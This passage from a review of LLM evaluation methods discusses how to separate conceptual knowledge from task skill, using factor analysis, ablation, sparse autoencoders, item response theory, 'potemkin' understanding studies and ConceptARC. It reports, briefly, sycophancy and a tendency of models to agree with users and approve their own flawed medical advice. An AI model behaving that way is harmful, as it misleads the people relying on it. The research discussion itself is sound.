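That conclusion would go too far, because the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and in such a mixed group almost any two abilities rise together. Among children aged four to eighteen, shoe size and vocabulary rise together too, and a single factor, age, would account for much of the variation in both. But you couldn't use shoe size to find out which of two four-year-olds knows the word "pet". The first component does rise with the amount of compute used to train a model. Among models of similar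 size and quality, a single factor might account for much less of the variation.

The table also contains only averages over many questions. Two models can have the same GSM8K score but fail on different kinds of problem, and analysing the averages would not reveal this difference. The models had also been trained on the kinds of question in each benchmark, and this training may have filled in the conceptual gaps that an evaluator would look for.

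A strong general factor also appears without any fine-tuning. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and found that the benchmarks are more strongly related than current reporting practice implies. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) uses data from the same leaderboard to estimate a general trait and separate domain abilities for each model. Its rankings were more accurate than those of the methods it was compared with. For a test of a particular concept, a general factor is best treated as a baseline, because the interesting results are models that do better or worse on the concept than their general level would predict.

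### Testing only what a model already knows

Equal practice is meant to hold task skill constant so that differences in knowledge show. An older design holds knowledge constant instead. In *Measuring the Knowledge Acquisition-Utilization Gap in Pretrained Language Models*, Kazemnejad, Rezagholizadeh and colleagues (2023) built a separate test for each model from facts that the model had already got right.

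The researchers started with about 34,000 encyclopedic facts, such as that Barack Obama graduated from Harvard, and had each model fill in the last part of each one. A fact counted as known if the model completed it correctly. The researchers then turned the known facts into a search task. Given "Obama graduated from", the model had to pick the matching document out of several hundred. The wrong documents were similar to the right one, and might say that Obama earned a degree from Stanford or that Bill Gates earned one from Harvard. The wording came from random templates, so a model could not find the right document by looking for shared words. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 60% of its known facts and tested it on the other 40%.

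If a model completes 40% of the facts and then finds the right document for 75% of those, its usable knowledge is 0.40 × 0.75 = 30% of the facts. It lacks 60% of the facts and has another 10% that it does not use. Kazemnejad and colleagues found both kinds of gap in every model they tested. In OPT, a family of models from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, the first gap shrank as the models grew, but the second stayed about the same. The smallest OPT model could complete 34% of the facts. Only the largest, with about 100 times as many parameters, could reliably use that many in the search task.

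The researchers also tried to rule out weak training as the cause. They varied the number of known facts and the number of wrong documents in training, and the results changed little. But all the models did much worse when the practice questions and the test questions covered different relations, such as places of birth in one and universities in the other.

This last result is a problem for any method that treats task skill as one number. The models had practised the search task and knew the facts, but their skill did not carry over fully to relations they had not practised. Practice on geography questions might therefore not prepare such models for a test on antonyms.

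The 2023 study is mainly of historical interest, since all its models are small and old by current standards. Its definition of knowledge is also weak, because completing a sentence is itself a proxy task. A model may complete "was born in" with "London" just because many people in the data were born there. Such lucky guesses would be counted as known facts and later as unused knowledge. The search task was also demanding, since a single close rival among hundreds of documents was enough to make an answer wrong. The study therefore shows that success at one of its two tasks often does not carry over to the other, but it can't establish how much knowledge goes unused in absolute terms.

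### Damaging one ability at a time

A benchmark mixes several abilities, and the remaining methods estimate how much each contributes. In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) did this by damaging a model. If a benchmark depends on deductive reasoning, a model should do worse on it after losing some of that ability.

They defined ten abilities, including deductive reasoning, quantitative reasoning and recall of long-term knowledge, and had a language model write 2,000 four-option questions for each. They used these questions to find the parameters that matter most for the ability. A parameter's importance was the size of its value multiplied by its gradient, which is the rate at which the model's error changes when the parameter changes. The product approximates how much the error would change if the parameter were zero. They then set the most important 1.024% of the parameters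 to zero, choosing only from the layers that process each token's vector separately and sparing those that pass information between tokens. Finally, they ran the damaged model on ten benchmarks and computed an Ability Impact Score:

AIS = (score before − score after) / (score before − chance score)

A score of 1 means the damage removed all of the model's above-chance performance, and 0 means it had no effect.

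In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, every benchmark depended on more than one ability, and some depended most on abilities other than the one they are meant to test. LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, depended most on temporal reasoning and common sense, and only modestly on deduction. GSM8K depended more on long-term knowledge and on understanding relations between entities than on quantitative reasoning. Some kinds of damage to the model raised accuracy on LogiQA, by one or two percentage points, and on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to. Kim and colleagues suggest that irrelevant knowledge can distract a model, although changes this small could also be noise.

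The damage may have been less selective than the labels suggest. Zeroing the parameters for quantitative reasoning lowered the model's score on GSM8K from 77.3% to 74.2%, an impact of 0.04, and its score on NQ-Open from 17.9% to 13.6%, an impact of 0.24. Arithmetic should matter more for the word problems in GSM8K than for the trivia in NQ-Open. A more likely explanation is that the damage also affected something more general, and that performance on NQ-Open, where the model was already weak, is more easily disrupted.

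All ten sets of diagnostic questions have four options, so the parameters that matter for "deduction" may include some that matter for choosing among options. Damaging these would lower scores on other multiple-choice benchmarks, whatever their subject. Ten human experts identified the ability a question tests 92.2% of the time, which supports the labels on the questions but not those on the parameters. A good control would be to repeat the procedure with multiple-choice questions that require almost no knowledge or reasoning, and to subtract the effect. It would also be useful to compare the damage with that from random deletions of the same size.

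Benchmark Profiling has so far covered three models of seven to eight billion parameters. Their profiles were moderately similar, averaging 0.64 on an index from 0 to 1. Within these limits, the method gives good evidence that a label such as "logic" is not enough to determine what a benchmark measures, but much weaker evidence about what the benchmark does measure.

### Breaking a score down by concept

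A benchmark's average score can hide large differences between topics. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, cite a model that scored 54% overall on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, but between 27% and 74% on individual topics. Because human-made topic labels are coarse, the researchers took much finer ones from the model itself.

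They relied on a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vectors as combinations of a small number of features out of a list of many thousands. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, and another program gives it a label such as "coding syntax". For every benchmark question, the researchers recorded how active each feature was, averaged over the tokens. The model's score for a concept is the average of its results on all the questions, weighted by this activity:

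concept score = Σ (result × activity) / Σ activity

Suppose a model answers three questions. A concept has an activity of 0.8 in the question that the model gets wrong, and 0.2 and 0 in the two that it gets right. The model's plain accuracy is 67%, but its score for the concept is 0.2 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 20%.

Bohacek and colleagues applied this method to five open models and more than a dozen benchmarks. They found weaknesses that other researchers had already documented, such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They also found that the main set of ten benchmarks was missing 314 of the concepts in the Llama model's list, including legal concepts and concepts about the assistant's own instructions. The method requires only one small computation beyond running the benchmarks.

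A concept score of this kind is still a task score. It shows which questions a model fails, but not whether the model lacked the knowledge or had trouble with the format. If questions about contracts are long and have confusing options, a model that understands contracts will still get a low score on the concept "contract".

A question can also activate features it doesn't test. One of the ten concepts with the highest coverage across the benchmarks was discussions of English Premier League football. The researchers had a language model judge which concepts were relevant to each benchmark, and it accepted between 4.9% and 34.5% of those in the Llama list. They suggest repeating the analysis with only the relevant concepts, which seems a sensible default.

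A more basic problem is that the list contains only concepts the autoencoder has found in a model. If the model never learned what a Nash equilibrium is, there may be no feature for it, and the method will not reveal the gap. The method is most useful for finding uneven performance on concepts the model does represent, which an evaluator can then test more carefully.

### Item response theory

Psychologists have long estimated several abilities from a single set of answers without looking inside anyone's head. Item response theory assumes that a person's chance of answering a question correctly depends on their ability and on the properties of the question. In the version with two abilities, the formula is

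P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b))

The two θs are the test taker's abilities, and b is the question's difficulty. The weights a₁ and a₂ measure how strongly the question depends on each ability. A program estimates all these numbers together from a table of which models answered which questions correctly.

Let θ₁ be a model's grasp of a concept and θ₂ its skill at the task, with 0 as the average for each. Model D is weak on the concept (θ₁ = −1) but excellent at the task (θ₂ = 3), while Model E is fairly good at both (θ₁ = 1, θ₂ = 1). Each model's abilities add up to 2, because D's skill at the task makes up for its weak grasp of the concept. Both models therefore have an 88% chance of correctly answering a question with both weights at 1 and a difficulty of 0.

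Whether this is realistic depends on the question. A model that is good at eliminating implausible options may well get by with little knowledge. But if a question requires both abilities, an evaluator should convert each into a probability in the same way and multiply the two, as in the formula from the previous section. D then has a 27% chance of grasping the concept and a 95% chance of managing the task, so its chance of doing both is only 26%. E's chance of doing both is 53%. An evaluator who fits the additive formula to such questions will misjudge models with uneven abilities, the ones that matter most here.

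Even where the formula fits, this question cannot distinguish D from E. A question that depends only on task skill can, because D has a 95% chance of answering it correctly and E has a 73% chance. Like a matched control, item response theory therefore requires questions that draw on the two abilities in different proportions.

The answers also don't determine what the abilities are, because the model would fit them equally well if we replaced concept skill and task skill with their sum and difference and adjusted the weights to match. Researchers who let the program find the abilities usually choose one such solution, then name each ability by looking at which questions depend on it. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) objects that abilities found this way are a product of the analysis and not a hypothesis that the data could refute. It instead follows MMLU's designers in fixing in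 advance which questions belong to which ability. *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) also fixes the abilities in advance, using a table that links mathematics questions to 35 of them. This makes the result easier to interpret, provided that the table is right.

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, is an example of letting the program find the abilities. Ai2 used the answers of 100 language models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, and shares the fitted model on Hugging Face. Six of the benchmarks were meant to measure general reasoning and ten to measure safety. The program was not given these labels, but it found two main factors that matched this division, and found them again each time the researchers repeated the analysis. The table shows how strongly some of the benchmarks correlate with each factor. The sign of a factor is arbitrary,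 and here safer models score higher on benchmarks that correlate negatively with the safety factor.

| Benchmark | Intended to measure | Correlation with reasoning factor | Correlation with safety factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Reasoning | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| HarmBench | Refusal of harmful requests | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| XSTest | Refusal of harmful but not harmless requests | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| BBQ | Freedom from social stereotypes | 0.85 | −0.06 |
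| WMDP | Lack of dangerous knowledge | −0.89 | 0.21 |

BBQ is the clearest case of a task demand. One of its questions, about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, is meant to reveal prejudice about age, but the model also has to keep track of who did what. A low score may therefore come from poor reading rather than prejudice. WMDP has the opposite problem. Models get credit for not supplying dangerous knowledge, so a model can look safe because it is too weak to answer.

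The analysis also showed that some benchmarks mix items that measure different things. WildJailbreak consists mostly of attempts to trick a model into doing harm, and scores on these items correlated with the safety factor. But 250 of its 2,250 items are harmless requests included to check whether the model refuses too much, and scores on these correlated more with reasoning, so a single average over both groups is hard to interpret.

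Knowing the factors helps predict individual answers. BenchMIRT correctly predicted whether a model would get an unseen question right 79% of the time, compared with 70% for a method that used only the model's average on the benchmark. But Ai2 found that the plain average was slightly better for ranking models by their performance on randomly chosen new questions. The models in the analysis were all released by March 2025.

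The factors also depend on the data analyzed. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applied the same kind of analysis to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models and found three factors: strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and harm that depends on context. A single ability in Ai2's analysis may thus be several in another. Evaluators can also adapt the analysis to target a known shortcut. *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory* (Uebayashi, Masui and colleagues, 2026) adapted it for benchmarks that combine images and text, where many questions can be solved from the image or the text alone.

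All these analyses rely on differences between models. If the models that know more are also better at multiple choice, the analysis will merge the two abilities into one factor. Ai2's reasoning factor may well include some skill at multiple choice. To separate knowledge from task skill, the evaluator needs models in which the two don't rise and fall together, or questions that present the same knowledge in more than one format. For the older and newer models on MMLU, changing the format exposed the difference.

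## Testing one concept through several tasks

A teacher can test whether a child has the concept "pet" with a crossing-out sheet, but she can also ask what a pet is, have the child sort pictures into pets and other animals, ask for an example that isn't in the pictures, or ask what would have to change for the fox to count as a pet. Each activity requires different skills, but if the child has one concept and uses it throughout, the answers should agree. If the child explains that pets live with people and then puts the fox among the pets, at least one of the answers doesn't come from a sound grasp of the concept.

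*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts a framework that Campbell and Fiske published in 1959 for checking psychological tests. Measurements of the same concept should agree even when the methods differ (convergent validity), and they should agree more closely than measurements of different concepts (discriminant validity). If different concepts appear related mainly when measured with the same method, the method is probably responsible. The 2026 paper applies these checks to 56 benchmarks by comparing how they rank models. Other researchers apply the idea within a single model by comparing its answers about one concept across several tasks.

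### Keystone questions

Most people accept a good exam mark as evidence that someone understands a concept, even though an exam contains only a tiny fraction of the questions one could ask about it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why this inference works for people and may not work for models. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, and each misunderstanding produces a regular pattern of errors. For example, someone who believes that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question can reveal the mistake.

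To make this exact, let X be all the texts that bear on a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation is a function f that gives each text in X the value 1 if it counts as valid and 0 if it doesn't. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. Let Fₕ be all the interpretations that people can have, including the mistaken ones. A keystone set S is a minimal set of texts for which the following holds:

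if f is in Fₕ and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

In other words, a person who gets the keystone questions right can't have any of the misunderstandings that people have.

The interpretations that models can have form another set, Fₗ. If this set contains a misunderstanding that no person has, a model may answer every keystone question correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

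Keystone questions are therefore valid for models if Fₗ = Fₕ. This condition is stricter than necessary, because the questions would also work if models had only some of the human misunderstandings. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from psychological testing. Test-makers design a test's scoring and interpretation for a particular human population, so the interpretation can fail for anyone or anything outside it.

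The assumption about people is easier to attack. Many students learn a definition by heart and can't apply it, so a definition alone is hardly a keystone even for them. The framework also doesn't allow for slips. A single wrong answer makes f differ from f\*, although a native speaker who says "swimmed" still knows the grammar. Neither objection justifies giving models human exams and taking the marks at face value, but both make it harder to tell whether a model that defines a concept and then misapplies it is failing in a way no person would.

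### Defining a concept and then using it

Mancoridis and colleagues measured how often such failures occur in seven models. They chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, such as the haiku, 9 ideas from game theory, such as the Nash equilibrium, and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. Each model first had to define each concept, and the researchers graded the 224 definitions themselves. They then set three tasks:

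- classify: decide whether an example is a true instance of the concept;
- generate: write an instance that meets some additional constraints;
- edit: change or complete an example so that it becomes, or stops being, an instance.

The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The potemkin rate is the share of a model's answers about a concept that are wrong when it has defined that concept correctly. Across all models, the rate was 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both generating and editing.

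The classification figure is on a different scale from the other two. Random guessing gets half of the classification questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate on that task to make 1 mean no better than chance. The models gave wrong answers to about 27.5% of the classification questions. They are unlikely to generate or edit an example correctly by luck, so the generation and editing rates are plain error rates and shouldn't be halved. Without the doubling, classification would look like the easiest of the tasks instead of the hardest.

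The doubling can be justified as a correction for guessing. In the formula p = kt + (1 − kt)g, setting g to 0.5 gives an error rate of (1 − kt)/2, and doubling this leaves 1 − kt. If a model guesses at random whenever it fails to grasp the concept or manage the task, the scaled rate estimates how often that happens. A scaled rate of 0.55 therefore doesn't mean that models were wrong more than half the time, but the scaled rate is better than the raw one for comparing tasks. Like any single score, it can't separate knowledge from task skill, so a rate of 0.40 on "generate" could be due to weak task skill alone.

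The results for the three domains suggest that task demands matter a great deal. The following table shows the rates averaged across the seven models.

| Domain | Classify (doubled) | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Game theory | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Psychological biases | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.29 |

In game theory, generation was by far the hardest task. The prompts could require a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes, in which no player can do better without another doing worse. A person who understands the concept might well fail this without pencil and paper. Gemini 2.0 failed all of these generation tasks, but classified examples from the same domain better than most of the other models. Each model wrote only one example per concept, so its generation result in game theory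 depends on at most nine answers.

In psychology, the models generated examples of biases more reliably than they recognised them. For classification, they had to decide whether the writers of 40 Reddit posts about possible overreactions showed biases such as "naive cynicism". The correct answer was the majority view of three psychologists, though people could reasonably disagree with such judgements. The models' results fit the hypothesis of *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) that models, unlike people, may be able to create what they don't understand. The game theory results point the other way, so a general gap between creating and understanding would not explain both.

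*KLEAR* (2026), a Korean benchmark, gives more direct evidence that results depend on how hard the knowledge is to apply. Its questions require the same knowledge at every level, but applying it gets harder from one level to the next. Among three Korean models, failures of application rose from 37.3% of all failures at the lowest level to 76.9% at the highest. When the evaluators supplied statements about how to apply the knowledge, in addition to the knowledge itself, all eight models tested improved at the highest level, by 2.9 to 15.3 percentage points. A potemkin rate thus depends partly on how demanding the researchers make the tasks, and a different choice of constraints could raise or lower it for the same models.

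Mancoridis and colleagues did not measure how people perform on the same questions. They present examples of errors that someone who understood the concept would not make. Some are convincing, but because the examples were selected, they can't show how often people who define a concept correctly go on to misapply it. People probably do this less often than the models with haikus, but whether the same is true with payoff tables and Reddit posts is unknown.

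The researchers responded to the objection that a definition is too weak a keystone by running a simulation in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly to pass the keystone. This improved later performance only modestly. However, they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered all ten further questions correctly. A model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would do this in only 35% of cases (0.9¹⁰), so the test doesn't separate partial knowledge and occasional slips from real misunderstanding.

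### Checking a model against its own answers

A model that misapplies a concept may have a consistent but mistaken idea of it, or it may use different ideas on different occasions. Researchers can test for the second possibility without knowing the right answer by having the model judge its own output. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) introduced a measure of this kind and found that even the best models of the time often contradicted themselves.

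Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five instances and five non-instances of each of the 32 concepts. In a separate query, they asked each model whether each text it had written was an instance. They doubled the share of contradictions to get an incoherence score, on which 1 again means chance. The average score was 0.22, which means contradictions in 11% of cases. GPT-4o scored 0.64, while o3-mini, which was trained to reason before it answers, scored 0.03.

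The paper also introduces an automated procedure that works for any subject. If a model answers an MMLU question correctly, it has to write five new questions about the same concept and answer them. It then writes a version of each answer with a subtle error. The same model grades all the answers in fresh queries. It should accept the original answers and reject the altered ones, and any other verdict counts as a potemkin. Potemkins made up 31% of verdicts, which the paper doubles to give a rate of 0.62.

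The researchers call this a lower bound. If the model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the verdict was wrong, and they take both as signs of a misunderstanding. If the model accepts a wrong answer, the error goes undetected, so the true rate must be higher. This argument works for errors, but not every error is a misunderstanding of the concept. The model may have made an arithmetic slip or written an ambiguous question. It may also have failed to plant a real error, in which case its correct verdict that the "altered" answer is right counts against it. Planting subtle errors is a separate skill from understanding the concept. The 0.62 is therefore a lower bound on mistakes at any step of the test, not on missing concepts.

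Campbell and Fiske's requirement of agreement also applies to these two measures. If both detect muddled concepts, the same models should score high on both. Claude 3.5 had the second-highest incoherence score of the nine models but the lowest rate in the automated procedure, at 0.36. Gemini 2.0 had a low incoherence score of 0.09 but the highest automated rate, at 0.86. Some disagreement is expected because the two procedures used different subjects, but the rankings differ too much for either number to serve as a general measure of how well a model understands concepts.

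### The same design with newer models

These models are all several generations old, and newer ones may well define and apply the concept of a haiku without trouble. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) applied the design to puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (unrelated to the school questions also called ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In the standard test, the solver applies the rule to one new grid. *PotARCin* added five tasks: write a program that carries out the rule, judge whether five pairs follow it, produce a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an output to a possible input.

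The concept in each puzzle is an exact rule, so a program can check every answer without relying on psychologists' opinions. Five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 63–89% of 400 public puzzles in the standard way, but passed all five added tasks on only 21–58%. The models' ranking also changed. Kimi K2.5 scored lowest on the standard test, at 63.4%, but passed all five added tasks on 38.6% of the puzzles, about as many as Claude. MiniMax M2.5 scored higher than Kimi on the standard test but passed all five added tasks on only 20.6%.

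Some of this drop comes from requiring success in all five tasks. A model that succeeded in each task 85% of the time, independently, would pass all five on 44% of the puzzles. The models did 7.4 to 18.5 points better than independence would predict, so success in one task was correlated with success in the others. This is weak evidence of a shared rule, because easy puzzles are easy in every task. The drop by itself also doesn't show that the models lack the rule.

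Beger and colleagues tested whether using different tasks reveals failures that repeating one task would not. They retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles it had passed in all five tasks. At least one failure appeared in 25.5% of trials when they gave the model each task once, and in 20.2% when they gave it a single task five times. The difference is statistically significant but small, and it shrinks to 15.0% against 14.4% without the task of producing a new pair. Most of the failures on these puzzles therefore look like ordinary unreliability, which an evaluator could have found by repeating the same task.

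The researchers also compared the models' programs with their answers in other tasks, keeping only programs that passed the puzzle's own examples. The programs agreed with 99.1% of the right answers and 21.1% of the wrong ones. This gap is largely to be expected, since a correct program will nearly always disagree with a wrong answer. But the low agreement on wrong answers does show that most of the errors didn't come from faithfully applying a mistaken rule, because the model had written the right rule as a program and still gave an answer that broke it.

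So either the model did not use the rule at all in the other task, or it tried to and made a mistake. Beger and colleagues call the result a "Potemkin-like failure mode", which fits the first explanation better. But they ran most of the models at low reasoning effort, which makes mistakes more likely. The models passed all five tasks on 1–8% of 50 new puzzles that they could not have seen in training. This test also lacks a proper human comparison, because the researchers only checked that at least one team member other than the puzzle's author could solve each one in the standard way.

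### Consistent models and their mistakes

Many developers now have a model write code or medical advice and then review it. The review is hard to interpret if the model applies a concept differently when judging than when writing. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) therefore measures how often ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, apply concepts consistently across the two roles. Its 3,951 test instances cover 491 concepts, which the models themselves identified in questions from five benchmarks.

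The 12 tests fall into three groups. In the first, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that either "none of the above" or a different option becomes correct, and then solves the new question. In the second, it writes an answer with sound, wrong or incomplete reasoning, as instructed, and then judges whether the reasoning is of that kind. In the third, it writes examples or attributes of a concept and then checks them. An instance counts as consistent if the later answer fits the earlier instruction.

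Since luck helps more in some tests than in others, Mancoridis and Hitzig corrected the agreement rate C for the rate expected by chance, c:

corrected score = (C − c) / (1 − c)

Chance is 1/5 for choosing "none of the above" among five options, 1/4 for the other multiple-choice test, and 1/2 for the ten tests with a yes-or-no verdict. When the models had to write a right answer with wrong reasoning and then recognise it as such, they were consistent 79% of the time, which gives a score of (0.79 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.58. For incomplete reasoning, they were consistent 46% of the time, which gives −0.08, slightly worse than chance.

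This correction assumes that a model without a stable concept answers yes and no equally often. But in all ten yes-or-no tests, "yes" is the consistent answer. A model that always said yes would get a perfect score on these ten, and would average 0.83 over all 12 even if it guessed on the other two. The average in the medical part of the study was 0.66. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not separated consistency from a tendency to say yes.

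A model can also lose points by being strict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.23 when it had to confirm that an example had every attribute it had listed, and −0.48 when it had to confirm that every item in its list was a valid example. But it scored a perfect 1.00 when it had to confirm that an example lacked at least one of the listed attributes. A model that rarely accepts a whole list as correct would produce this pattern whatever concepts it has. Some of the contradictions also seem to concern vague wording more than concepts. Gemini 2.5 described the six-yard line in a football stadium as clearly marked, frequently observed and strategically important, and then denied that it had all these attributes. A simple control would be to also ask the opposite question about the same text. If a model agrees both that its example is valid and that it is invalid, its answers show a habit of agreeing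 and give no evidence that it has the concept.

*Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) trains models on the assumption that greater consistency brings greater accuracy, and the 2023 work on generator-validator consistency reported that fine-tuning for consistency improved performance without labelled answers. Mancoridis and Hitzig found the opposite relationship when they compared models. They used 215 clinician-confirmed mistakes from medical conversations, such as failing to tell a heart patient with chest tightness to seek urgent care. For each model and each of 49 medical concepts, they calculated the share of the related mistakes that the model repeated.

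More consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for each model's accuracy on medical examination questions. In the fitted equation, the coefficient for consistency was 1.116, which means that a model with a consistency score 0.2 higher has about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake. If the less consistent model repeats 30% of the mistakes, the more consistent one would repeat about 35%. Mancoridis and Hitzig call this the consistency dilemma because consistency makes a model easier to build into an automated process but is also associated with more errors.

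One explanation is that a model can apply a wrong idea as consistently as a right one. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will define, recognise and write haikus consistently, but always incorrectly. A model with the wrong idea of when chest pain is urgent may likewise give bad advice and then approve it. If this were the main cause, though, one might expect each model to make more mistakes on the concepts it applies most consistently. Mancoridis and Hitzig looked for this relationship and found none. The coefficient fell to 0.147 and was far from statistically significant.

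They also point to the test with incomplete reasoning, because many of the medical mistakes are omissions. Without this test, the coefficient falls from 1.116 to 0.617 and is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the small number of models. But a model scores well on this test by recognising that the reasoning is incomplete, which should help it notice missing safety advice, so the test's influence on the result remains puzzling.

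A tendency to agree could explain the relationship. A model that readily says yes will approve its own work and get a high consistency score, and it may also go along with a patient who wonders whether chest tightness is just anxiety. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the comparison covers at most ten models, so some other difference between them, such as how their developers trained them, may be responsible. Although the finding is good evidence against choosing a medical model because it agrees with itself, it doesn't indicate that making a given model more consistent would cause more mistakes.

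### What agreement is evidence for

Testing a concept through several tasks can reveal more than testing it through one. Let kᵢ be how well a model knows concept i, and tⱼ its skill at task j. After correction for guessing, the expected score is kᵢtⱼ. Suppose a model scores 0.72 in classifying antonyms and 0.48 in producing them, and 0.36 and 0.24 in the same tasks with Nash equilibria. It scores twice as high with antonyms in both tasks, so it knows antonyms twice as well, provided that each task requires the same skill for both concepts. Testing that assumption takes at least two tasks, because the evaluator has to check whether the ratio between the concepts' scores stays the same across tasks. But the four scores don't determine how well the model knows either concept. They fit a k of 0.8 for antonyms and 0.4 for Nash equilibria, with task skills of 0.9 and 0.6, but they fit equally well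 with k values of 1 and 0.5 and task skills of 0.72 and 0.48. To distinguish between these possibilities, the evaluator still needs a matched control for at least one of the tasks.

The proviso clearly fails in the potemkin benchmark. The models did better at classification in game theory than in psychology, but far worse at generation. If each task required one fixed skill, they would have done better at both tasks in the same domain. When the tasks change this much with the concept, it is hard to attribute a disagreement between their results to the concept.

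The results of two tasks may also conflict for a more basic reason. A generator has to choose one answer from many acceptable ones, while a validator only has to accept or reject the answer it is given. *UQ* (2025), which tests models on unsolved questions, found that a model that is better at producing answers is not necessarily better at judging them. A model may even represent the same concept by different vectors in different question formats. A single contradiction therefore shows very little unless the model does both tasks well with other concepts of similar difficulty.

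Agreement between tasks can mislead too, because general ability raises scores in every task. *Is Your LLM Really Mastering the Concept?* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests concepts through a party game. Four of six players receive a word such as "football" and the other two receive a related word such as "basketball". All players describe their word without naming it, then vote to expel whoever seems to have the other word. The researchers turned statements from 500 games into 5,733 questions, such as which of two concepts a description fits. The models' results on these questions correlated at 0.89 with how often they won the game.

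Xu and colleagues take this as confirmation that the game measures conceptual knowledge. The result meets the requirement of convergence, although the questions come from the games and so are not an independent check. But a player also has to bluff, guess what others know and vote sensibly, and models that do this well are probably better at answering questions of any kind. Showing that the game measures concepts in particular would require its results to correlate more strongly with scores on questions about concepts than with scores on, say, an arithmetic test.

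Agreement across tasks is most informative when it is specific to a concept. Suppose a model can define antonyms and recognise, produce and correct examples of them, but does badly at all four tasks with Nash equilibria. If the formats are the same, neither weak task skill nor general ability explains the contrast well. If the model fails only at producing Nash equilibria, and can produce other payoff tables of the same size, the evaluator has found something it can't do with the concept. Such tests need many concepts in identical formats, with several answers in each, whereas the potemkin benchmark often had only one. They also need an outside standard of correctness, because otherwise a model that applies a mistaken rule consistently would pass.

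## Grading the stated rule as well as the answer

The classmate who crossed out the fox because of the trees behind it would have revealed the shortcut if the teacher had asked for a reason. Researchers can ask a model to state the rule behind its answer and grade both. A right answer with a wrong rule suggests that the model used a shortcut. If the rule is right but the answer is wrong, that suggests the model had trouble with the task.

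### Sixteen concepts in 480 puzzles

Most of this work uses ConceptARC, which Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) introduced in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*. Its puzzles have the same form as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) puzzles in *PotARCin*. The solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. A solver may infer the right rule but miscolour a cell, or infer a wrong rule that happens to give the right grid.

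ARC puzzles are often hard for people, and nobody had organised them by concept. Moskvichev and colleagues chose 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside", "centre" and "count", and made ten puzzles by hand for each. Each puzzle has three test grids, for a total of 480. In one puzzle about sameness, the solver must keep only the objects with the same shape. In another, the solver must keep only the lines that run in the same direction. A solver could get any one of these right without using the concept, so success across the whole group is better evidence that the solver understands it.

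The 415 people in their online study had three guesses per grid and solved 83–97% of them, depending on the concept. GPT-4 solved 3–33%.

### Three grades for a rule

By 2025 the best models matched people's accuracy on these puzzles. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger and colleagues examined whether the models had also found the intended rules. They gave the 480 test grids to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, as images and as text with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour. They also varied whether the models could run Python code and, for o3, how much it reasoned. The models had to give a rule in plain English and an output grid. For the human data, Beger and colleagues used first guesses from the 2023 study, whose participants had seen images.

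The researchers then gave each rule one of three grades:

- correct-intended: the rule fits the example pairs and captures the concept that the designers had in mind;
- correct-unintended: the rule fits the example pairs but relies on some other pattern;
- incorrect: the rule does not fit the example pairs.

In one puzzle, the input is a row of coloured cells and the output is the colour in the middle. One person wrote exactly that. Claude's rule was to find the colours that appear least often, sort their digits from low to high, and return the second one, or the only one if there is just one. The digits are arbitrary labels for colours, so their order should not matter. But the rule fitted the examples and gave the right answer. These invented rows show how that can happen:

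| Row | Middle colour | Result of Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 4 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 1 5 1 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 6 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 3 8 | 3 | 6 |

If the first two rows are the examples and the third is the test, either rule gives the right answer. Only a test like the fourth row distinguishes the two rules.

### Accuracy errs in both directions

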